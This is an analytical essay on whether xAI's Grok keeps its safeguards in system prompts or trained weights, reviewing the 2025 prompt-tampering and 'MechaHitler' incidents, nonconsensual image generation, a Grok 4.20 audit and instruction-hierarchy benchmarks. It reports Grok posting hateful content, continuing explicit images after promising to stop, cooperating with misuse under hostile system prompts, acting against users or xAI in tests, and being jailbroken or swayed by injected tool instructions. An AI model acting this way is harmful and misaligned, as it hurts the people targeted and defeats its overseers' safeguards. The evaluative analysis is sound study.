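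The episode mainly shows that one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else approving it. It is very weak evidence about refusal training, because businesses often tell a model which sources to use, and a well-trained model should do as they ask.

A change in Grok's replies doesn't prove that someone edited its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about the two men stayed softer after xAI removed the line. In tests that April, Grok no longer criticised them as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control, though different search results could also have softened the answers.

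### May 2025: South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone modified the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The wording of the instruction that circulated online came from Grok itself, and a model can get its own instructions wrong or invent them.

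For several hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about how often HBO had changed its name, a baseball player and a picture of a dog. When people complained, Grok apologised and then did it again. It told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The next day it cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" may have affected its answers on that subject too.

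xAI called the modification unauthorised and restored the old prompt. It also said that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised stricter checks and a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and began publishing its prompts.

The incident is good evidence that a prompt can control what Grok talks about, but not that its refusals were weak. Grok seems to have applied its developer's instruction to every conversation, including those where the instruction made no sense. A model with excellent refusal training might have done the same. It would have needed some other habit, such as firmly insisting on accuracy, to resist a false claim from its developer.

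### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some of them unprovoked. xAI disabled the account that day.

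Many people blamed the line about politically incorrect claims, and xAI deleted it. But in a statement late on 11 July, xAI blamed different text, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. At about 11 in the evening on 7 July, an update had started adding an old set of instructions to the account's prompt, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour stops, and had traced the trouble to three instructions:

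- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and match any hostility in a thread. xAI deleted the old instructions and rebuilt the system that had added them. It then simulated the threads that had triggered this behaviour to check that the problem had gone.

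The timing fits this explanation better than the popular one. The line about politically incorrect claims had been in the prompt since about 6 July, so if it alone had caused the worst posts, they should have started sooner. Grok 4 came out on 9 July with nearly the same line in its prompt, and no comparable outburst seems to have followed. But xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, and the text it blamed was missing from its public record of Grok's prompts. The two sets of instructions may also have worked together.

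xAI said, too, that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, and that no other service using Grok had the problem. If that is right, the added text was necessary for the posts. It doesn't follow that the weights played no part, because the same text might have had little effect on a model with different training.

Musk blamed more than the prompt. On 9 July, he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to use the system prompt to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative (2025) quotes him. The foundation model is the base model, so by his account the weights were part of the problem.

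In his second remark, Musk seems to have meant the text Grok learned from in pre-training, so it is still not an admission of weak refusal training. Developers can influence that text by choosing what to include and how often. For example, OpenAI showed GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets because it considered Wikipedia higher quality, according to CBS News. The remark does show that Musk tried to solve the problem with the prompt first and found that it wasn't enough.

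### Replaying the old prompts

The New York Times later ran something close to a controlled test. It used the API to send Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, preceded by xAI's prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that this reproduced how Grok would have answered under each prompt.

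One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". With the early July version that encouraged politically incorrect answers, it said the data pointed to the left. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Without any of these prompts, Grok was much more neutral, and its answers resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

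However, Grok continued to lean left on abortion and discrimination whatever xAI put in its prompts. That fits Musk's complaint that he couldn't get the model he wanted by rewriting its instructions.

This is better evidence than the incidents, because the Times asked the same questions each time. It supports the view that xAI used prompts to shape behaviour that it might have shaped in training. But the prompts changed Grok's political opinions, and the critics' third premise is about safety. A model whose opinions change easily may still refuse to write ransomware under every one of those prompts.

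### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Soon after Grok 4 came out, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When Willison demanded a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Others saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

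No change to the prompt caused Grok 4 to search for Musk's opinions. Its instructions did not mention them and told it to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok had inferred that it should look for Musk's views because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4 from xAI, and so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The wording of the question mattered a good deal. When a user asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a longer answer and compared the arguments on each side.

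xAI's repair was a new instruction, which Willison quotes. Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI added another for a related problem. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the jokes about the previous week's posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

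This incident fits the critics' third premise best. The unwanted habit came from the trained model's reasoning, and xAI countered it with a few sentences in the prompt. The company evidently saw this as a stopgap, since its prompt on 13 July included the comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Still, many developers would patch a fault that way while they retrained the model, and seeking Musk's opinion on abortion is unrelated to refusing dangerous requests.

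### Bicking's inference

On 10 July, Willison suggested that the published lines had caused the antisemitic posts. He then added a reply from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all. But even if a prompt had unlocked the behaviour, Bicking argued, the fact that it could do so "speaks to a much looser approach to model safety" at xAI than elsewhere (Willison quotes the comment in full). The argument has four steps:

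1. A small change to the prompt led Grok to produce racist, Nazi and sexually violent material.
2. The same change would not do that to other companies' models.
3. The difference must come from training.
4. xAI therefore trains its models more loosely.

The change was larger than Bicking had reason to think, because he wrote before xAI's statement, when people were discussing a couple of published lines. The old instructions that xAI later blamed came to 11 lines and about 190 words, and they described Grok as "maximally based", slang for being proudly indifferent to what others think. Grok was also reading threads full of provocation. The strongest point in Bicking's favour is that the added text was mostly about tone and didn't mention Jews, Hitler or rape, yet by xAI's own account, instructions about tone made Grok abandon its core values.

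His claim about other models is the weakest part. He cites no test, and nobody seems to have published a test of Claude, Gemini or a GPT model with the blamed instructions and the same X threads. The Times replayed xAI's prompts only on Grok. SplxAI's and Microsoft's results support him indirectly, but GPT-4o also failed most of SplxAI's safety attacks, so the claim that other models can't be pushed into similar behaviour is too strong.

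A fair test would measure the share of hateful replies from Grok (*G*) and a rival (*R*), first with an ordinary prompt and then with the blamed instructions added:

extra effect on Grok = (*G* with − *G* without) − (*R* with − *R* without)

If the instructions raised Grok's share from 1% to 30% and the rival's from 1% to 5% (invented figures), the extra effect on Grok would be 25 percentage points, and Bicking would be right about that rival. The testers would have to use the models on sale in July 2025, since a newer Grok might behave quite differently. They would also have to reach both models without filters that could hide the replies.

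Even a large extra effect would not show what kind of training caused it. Perhaps Grok follows instructions more closely than its rivals do, including instructions to match the tone of a nasty thread. Researchers could check by adding a harmless instruction, such as to answer every post in rhyme. If Grok also followed that instruction more closely than the rival did, its general tendency to follow instructions would explain at least part of the result. If it followed the instruction about as well as the rival but was much more likely to copy abuse, weak training against abuse would be the better explanation. Musk's comment about compliance points to the first explanation, but a model that obeys a provocative user when it should refuse has a safety problem in either case.

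The posts in the thread are another possible cause. A page of antisemitic jokes makes another one more likely, and xAI says that Grok reinforced hateful views already present in a thread. But this can't explain the replies that users had done nothing to provoke. The unpublished code path doesn't rule out a problem with the model either, because the faulty code worked by adding instructions to the prompt. That changes which instructions were to blame, but it doesn't answer Bicking's question of why instructions could override the model's training.

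Imitation of familiar characters might also explain why so few words had so much effect. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software, notes that people get better code by asking a model to write like a famous programmer, because the training data contains enough material on that person for the model to imitate. A few words about being "based" and unafraid could similarly lead Grok to imitate a whole style of posting. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read thinks a badly phrased prompt and new training data probably both contributed, and suggests that Grok was also trying to be like Musk.

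If that is what happened, other models contain the same characters, because they learned from the same internet, and what matters is how firmly each company has trained its assistant not to play them. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes a researcher, Messing, who doubted that the deleted line was the cause and said he would try to prevent hateful replies in post-training rather than with a simple system prompt. Bicking is probably right that Grok 3 was weaker in this respect than its main rivals, but the incident alone can't establish that, because no rival faced the same conditions.

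### Hateful speech and help with crime

If Bicking is right about all four steps, xAI trained Grok only loosely against hateful speech. xAI's refusal policy on serious crime doesn't cover such speech, and neither do the heightened safeguards the company describes, which are for requests that might lead to terrorism, large-scale violence or weapons of mass destruction. Praising Hitler is vile but generally legal in the United States, so a model could do it repeatedly without breaking the refusal policy.

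So the July posts don't show that Grok would have helped someone make a bomb. They may have come from careless instructions and a choice about what to forbid.

The threats of sexual violence that CBS News lists among Grok's outputs are harder to dismiss, because xAI's list of forbidden activities includes violent crime. A threat is not the same as practical help, but the policy would plainly cover a request for detailed plans to attack a named person. If Grok answered requests like that on 8 July, a prompt about tone had weakened refusals that xAI wanted. The number of such requests, and the share Grok answered before and during the 16 hours, would be much better evidence for the critics than the posts about Hitler.

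Refusals of hateful and dangerous requests may also be connected, because a company that doesn't notice how its instructions affect hateful replies may not notice how they affect dangerous ones either. That is a reason to test Grok's refusals after every change to the prompt, but it is a guess about xAI's habits and can't replace measuring how often Grok answers dangerous requests.

### The images of January 2026

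The dispute over sexualised images began in late December 2025, after xAI merged its image-editing tools into X. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. The French nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. According to Fortune (2026), 2%, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. They included 30 of young or very young women or girls in bikinis or see-through clothes.

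Critics saw a possible cause in the safety prompt's statement that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean underage. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* that this clause could make Grok less likely to apply its rules on child abuse material to requests containing those words. He adds that naming the words might even draw the model's attention to them, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one.

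The clause may have done some harm, but it can't explain most of the images. Someone who asks Grok to put a woman in a bikini doesn't need to use either word, and nearly all of the images that AI Forensics examined appeared to show adults. The timing doesn't suggest that a prompt was the cause either. Siddiqui and colleagues report that requests to undress people were already common in the spring of 2025, and that one former worker on the image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of them. The change in December was that anyone with an X account could now use the tools.

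Making an image also involves systems other than the language model that receives the safety instructions. In systems of this kind, a language model may rewrite the user's request before passing it to an image generator, which has its own weights and training data. An image-recognition system can then check the picture before anyone sees it. A permissive sentence in the prompt might affect how the language model rewrites the request, but a good check on the finished picture would still catch a sexualised image of a child. Salvaggio points out that Grok already labelled some images as unsuitable for work. xAI could have used the same detection to block them.

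Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and is suing xAI over images of her, said on PBS that Grok replied acknowledging that she did not consent and saying it would stop, but then made more images, some of them more explicit. If her account is accurate, the text model could produce an appropriate refusal without affecting image generation.

Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts for any unexpected results. That might explain a few of the worst images, but not those that users got by asking for a bikini in plain English. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users. On 14 January, X said it had introduced "technological measures" to stop everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026). DiResta and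 Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, note that this took two weeks and that some users could still make such images afterwards. Washington Post reporters found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app.

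## What is gained and lost by keeping a safeguard in the prompt

xAI could quickly repair Grok after the antisemitic posts of July 2025 because the faulty instructions were in a prompt. For the same reason, they had been able to cause trouble overnight. Instructions that protect people are just as easy to add and to lose. The critics' fourth premise is that this makes a safeguard in a prompt less dependable than one in the weights.

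### What a prompt does well

The best example of a quick repair to Grok's refusals comes from late August 2025. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that a week after xAI published the Grok 4 card, the model still answered a plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent. By the next week it declined. The post attributes the change to a new filter on certain words and to the model now sometimes refusing. xAI later published safety instructions that it had apparently added to the prompt at about that time. Retraining and retesting a large model would probably have taken much longer.

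Prompts also let one model serve customers with different needs. In its December 2025 framework, xAI says it may answer restricted requests from users it has vetted, such as safety auditors and large businesses under contract. xAI can do that by removing a rule from their prompt, whereas firm refusals trained into the weights might require a second version of the model. Companies that cannot retrain Grok can also add rules to the prompt, as Microsoft did.

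Outsiders can read a published prompt and object to particular clauses, which they cannot do with weights. This helps only if the company publishes the prompt it is using, and xAI did not do so with the text it blamed for the July posts.

xAI also claims that a written policy makes refusals more precise. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give a reason to doubt this. They gave 13 models, none of them Grok, the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. They wanted to know whether a prompt helps a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones or just makes it readier to refuse both. To separate the two, they used a pair of measures from signal detection theory:

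d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

*H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and *FA*, for false alarms, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling the two kinds apart, and a lower *c* means it is more likely to refuse requests of either kind.

The average *c*, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.30 with prompts about refusing and 0.55 with prompts about answering. It was lower with the prompts about refusing for all 13 models. The differences in *d′*, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, which is typical of these results, lowering *c* from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals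 of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts made models refuse more without reliably making them more accurate.

xAI's prompt may do better than the ones in this study. It is long, it has exceptions for fiction and general questions, and Grok 4 reasons through it before replying. The study also tested its three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, *d′* depended far more on the model than on the prompt. If the same is true of Grok, its ability to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one that looks similar comes mostly from training. A policy about clear intent needs that ability more than most.

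### How a prompt can fail to be there

A single xAI employee changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone, and the stricter reviews that xAI promised in May did not stop the faulty update in July. Someone could also spoil a model's training, but new weights normally go through tests before release, so the company has more chances to notice the problem.

A company can also test one prompt and deploy another. The Grok 4 model card, dated 20 August 2025, reports that the model answered almost no harmful requests when the refusal policy was in the prompt. If xAI added the policy to its products only later that month, the card described a safer product than the one people were using. Or, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* suggests, the test may have been too easy because its requests openly stated a wish to do harm. A mismatch between the tested and deployed versions is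 less likely when the safeguard is in the weights, because a company usually tests and deploys the same model.

The risk of a missing safeguard grows with the number of products. Grok runs on X, in its own apps, in office software and through an API, and each can have its own instructions. In 2025, xAI dealt with this for two models by placing a fixed safety prefix before every conversation. Filters can be missing too. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 has them on "some deployment surfaces" but doesn't name the products that lack them.

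### The Grok 4.20 audit

A safety prompt can also be in place and lose out to other text. The most relevant evidence is an audit that xAI published in April 2026 with the Grok 4.20 card. xAI built its auditing tool on Petri 2.0, which came out of Anthropic. People wrote short starting scenarios, and the tool developed them into detailed situations designed to push the model towards a particular kind of bad behaviour. The results give the share of scenarios in which that behaviour appeared:

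| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cooperates with misuse as an agent | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The same, when the system prompt encourages misuse | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Validates a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Acts against the user | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Acts against xAI | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Mentions that it may be in a test | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

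xAI links the improvement on delusions to its training against flattery.

A system prompt that encouraged misuse made no difference to Grok 4, and Grok 4.1 cooperated slightly less with one than without. For Grok 4.20, such a prompt raised the rate of cooperation from 0.18 to 0.32, which xAI calls "a side effect of improved system prompt instruction following".

Other results in the card fit that explanation. xAI thinks the same skill may have made Grok 4.20 more honest on the MASK test. For the rows about acting against the user or xAI, xAI counts how often Grok acts, without being asked, against those in charge when they want something highly unethical, such as flooding a village on purpose. Grok 4.20 did so less often than its predecessors. A model that had become more loyal to whoever runs it would behave like this, and would also help more readily when its instructions call for harm.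 But xAI also penalised harmful behaviour during training, which could explain the drop without any change in loyalty.

xAI doesn't say how many scenarios it ran. With 50, the rise would be from 9 cases to 16, which could easily be chance. With 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

It is also unclear whether xAI's own instructions stayed in place during the test. xAI labels the harmful prompt an "override", which may mean that it replaced the normal prompt. In that case the audit tested Grok's trained refusals, and the most elaborate refusal training xAI has described failed in about a third of the scenarios. If xAI's instructions stayed in place, Grok followed the harmful prompt over them in those scenarios. Only the second reading counts directly against safety prompts, but the first counts at least as strongly against the view that training solves the problem.

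The weakness seems to be limited to longer tasks. In xAI's ordinary chat test, the same model had an answer rate of 0.00 when jailbreaks were placed in the system prompt. Mainly developers and business customers can exploit the weakness, because people who use the Grok app cannot write its system prompt. xAI can close a customer's account, but it has to notice the misuse first.

Later cards don't show whether xAI fixed this. For Grok 4.5, xAI reports that 0.73% of attacks succeeded, but that figure combines attacks in the user's message with attacks in the system prompt. SpaceXAI did not repeat the audit in the Grok 4.6 card.

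### Why obedience works both ways

A simple model shows why a safety prompt and a harmful prompt depend on the same skill. Suppose Grok does what its system prompt tells it with probability *q*. Otherwise it falls back on its training, which makes it refuse a dangerous request with probability *r*. With a safety prompt, its answer rate is

(1 − q)(1 − r)

and with a prompt that encourages misuse, it is

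q + (1 − q)(1 − r).

Suppose *r* is 0.8 (all figures here are invented). If better training in following instructions raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, the answer rate falls from 10% to 2% under the safety prompt and rises from 60% to 92% under the harmful prompt. Real models are more complicated, since refusal training should also make them less willing to obey a harmful prompt. But as long as a model treats all system prompts alike, training that lowers the answer rate under the safety prompt by improving instruction-following will also raise it somewhat under the harmful one.

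An instruction hierarchy is meant to break this link. Suppose a safety policy ranks above the harmful prompt, and the model applies the ranking correctly with probability *h*. The answer rate becomes

(1 − q)(1 − r) + (1 − h)q.

With *q* at 0.9 and *h* at 0.95, the answer rate is 6.5% instead of 92%. In this calculation, greater obedience reduces the answer rate only when *h* is larger than *r*, meaning the model ranks instructions more reliably than it refuses dangerous requests by itself. At an *h* of 0.6, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the answer rate from 30% to 38%.

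The ranking also needs enough levels, because placing the system prompt above the user doesn't guard against a harmful system prompt. xAI's coding model had a suitable ranking, with the safety policy above the rest of the system prompt. In its December 2025 framework, xAI says it trains its models to obey a hierarchy but doesn't list the levels, and the Grok 4.20 card doesn't mention a hierarchy at all. Grok 4.20 evidently didn't reliably rank a ban on misuse above a customer's request for that misuse.

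### How well models rank instructions

Models vary widely in this skill. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In one kind, the system prompt might forbid a word that the user then asks for, either openly or by requesting something that would naturally include it. In the other, the user sets a task and the model uses a tool to retrieve material that contains a hostile instruction.

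Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over a tool's output only 69.6% of the time. When users contradicted the system prompt, models did worst at obeying limits on which tools they could use, which is worrying for AI agents. Stricter wording in the prompt helped some models and not others. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security.

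*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, of eight models, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others gave both equal weight. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight.

The same work studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that usually sided with the user. The researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether it would follow the system prompt or the user. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, so training could probably improve considerably how a model ranks its instructions. But they tested this on only four conflicts, and every conflict in their benchmark concerned formatting, wording or style. Conflicts over safety might turn out differently, because refusal training already pushes a model towards obeying a safety rule, while nothing similar pushes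 it towards avoiding a particular word.

Research on model errors helps explain what better wording can fix. In *IHEval* (2025), most errors came from models treating the lower-ranking instruction as their main task. In other cases, models responded to both instructions at once. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to extract verbs from a message that also contained a request for a Spanish translation, it listed the verbs in Spanish.

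*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the failures of reasoning models by stage. A model may miss or misread an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly and then write a reply that doesn't follow that ranking. A clearer prompt might help a model that overlooks a rule. It seems much less likely to help one that ranks the instructions correctly but doesn't act on the ranking. That failure probably has to be addressed in training.

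Language may also matter. *Position, Role or Label?* (Moon et al., 2026) found that models followed the hierarchy more often when the conflicting instructions were in different languages. That is mildly reassuring for a developer whose safety prompt is in English but whose users write in many languages. It also suggests that if Grok's safeguards are weaker outside English, difficulty ranking instructions may not be the main cause.

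### Trained refusals also fail

This makes prompts worse than training only if trained refusals hold up better. Trained refusals also fail. Under attack, the most resistant of the five models that Ma and colleagues compared still gave unsafe replies to almost half of the requests. Even *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, the post that reported the July 2025 tests with direct requests, acknowledges that every major AI system can be jailbroken with enough effort.

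An average attack success rate can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that if a user finds one attack that works on every request, the system's resistance to other attacks no longer matters. Someone who obtains the weights can remove trained refusals altogether with further training.

The advantage of training is that the refusals are part of the weights, so they still work in a product whose prompt someone forgot to include, and a careless prompt edit can't delete them. That supports the critics on stability more than on resistance to attack. No published test of Grok has yet compared how well a rule resists attack in the prompt and in the weights.

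### What the filters add

For biological and chemical weapons, xAI uses filters in addition to Grok's prompt and weights. The filters detect steps towards a weapon, such as planning one, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials and using certain laboratory methods. xAI chose these steps with outside specialists, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. When a filter detects one, the user gets a short refusal. Because the filter is a separate model, a system prompt that makes Grok help with anything won't necessarily affect the filter.

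In xAI's tests, the filter for Grok 4.1 missed at most 3% of plain requests, but it missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests that included an attack on the filter. Under xAI's own release limit, a system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. The filter alone would meet that limit for plain requests but not for attacks. However, Grok can still refuse a request that gets past the filter. When xAI added jailbreaks to its general set of harmful requests, Grok 4.1 with reasoning answered 2% of them. If the filter and the model failed independently, about 0.4% of biology requests with an attack would succeed (20% of 2%). If the disguises that fooled one also fooled the other, up to 2% could succeed. These estimates are rough because the two results come from different sets of requests.

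xAI gives no rate for harmless questions that the filter blocks. A filter that works by topic will probably stop some legitimate biologists, which is the kind of over-refusal that the rest of xAI's policy tries to prevent.

The filters also leave gaps. In December 2025, xAI had none for nuclear weapons, arguing that its models had no secret nuclear information and that governments tightly control the materials. xAI had also left hacking to the refusal policy. By Grok 4.5, it listed safeguards specific to hacking, but its dedicated weapons filters still covered only biology and chemistry. Fraud and illegal drugs are not among the filtered subjects, so the prompt's reliability matters most for crimes like these.

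### How other developers divide the work

OpenAI's deliberative alignment method puts more of the policy into the weights. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to rank system messages first, then the developer's, then the user's. A safety rule in the system message can therefore outrank a business customer's instructions. But whoever runs a downloaded model can write all three kinds of message. The ranking can protect a business that runs the model from its users, but protection from the business itself has to come from refusals trained into the weights.

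Anthropic seems to use a different safeguard for its Claude model Fable 5. SpaceXAI's comparisons list the model as running "with fallback", which apparently means that another model answers some requests. SpaceXAI says it never silently does this with Grok 4.6, because it wants to preserve legitimate uses such as scientific research and protecting infrastructure. Sending a request to a weaker model limits the damage without relying on a prompt or a refusal, but users may get a worse answer without knowing why.

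### Negligence or "safety theater"

Where xAI keeps its safeguards matters little if refusals don't make anyone safer. Commenters argued about whether they do under *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One accepted that a model's raw abilities matter more than whether it refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but thought Grok's failure to refuse showed that xAI was negligent compared with other AI companies.

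Another commenter said that this confused existential risk, the risk that AI permanently destroys or disempowers humanity, with "brand safety". On this view, the danger from a system like Grok depends mainly on how capable it is, and teaching it not to say ugly things does nothing to stop a later version from taking over. The commenter called such training "safety theater" and said that ignoring it "is not negligence". The commenter added that a model trained never to refuse might be more useful for supervising other AI systems, though the effect was probably small and the training could instead make the model less useful for this.

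A reply started from xAI's position that safeguards, not a lack of ability, prevent Grok 4 from helping with biological and chemical weapons. If those safeguards don't work, the reply argued, xAI has failed at a basic safety task that it attempted, and either doesn't understand this or is lying about it. It would have been a better sign if xAI had openly called its current safeguards theatre, but it hasn't. The December 2025 framework supports this account of xAI's position, since xAI writes there that without safeguards, advanced models "could lower the barrier to entry" for people seeking such weapons.

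The reply is convincing about negligence. A company that says a safeguard protects people from weapons and doesn't make sure it works is careless by its own standard, even if outsiders think the safeguard is pointless. But the reply doesn't show that refusals reduce existential risk, so the second commenter may still be right about that.

They were also partly talking about different harms. The post's author was most concerned about people in crisis who might get instructions for hurting themselves. The second commenter did not think those instructions were seriously harming anyone, and generally preferred a more helpful model. The author's concern does not depend on an AI takeover being likely, and xAI evidently shares it, since its filters cover self-harm.

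The author also argued that xAI had not meant Grok to give these answers, because it had classifiers that were supposed to catch them but worked poorly. If so, the failures in July 2025 look more like careless work than a deliberate choice to be permissive. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* treats misuse through an API as a relatively small problem, partly because developers already largely know how to prevent it, and faults xAI for relying on its safeguards without having people try to break them. By that account, Grok's missing refusals were better evidence of how little safety work xAI could do, or chose to do, than of how much damage the model was likely to cause.
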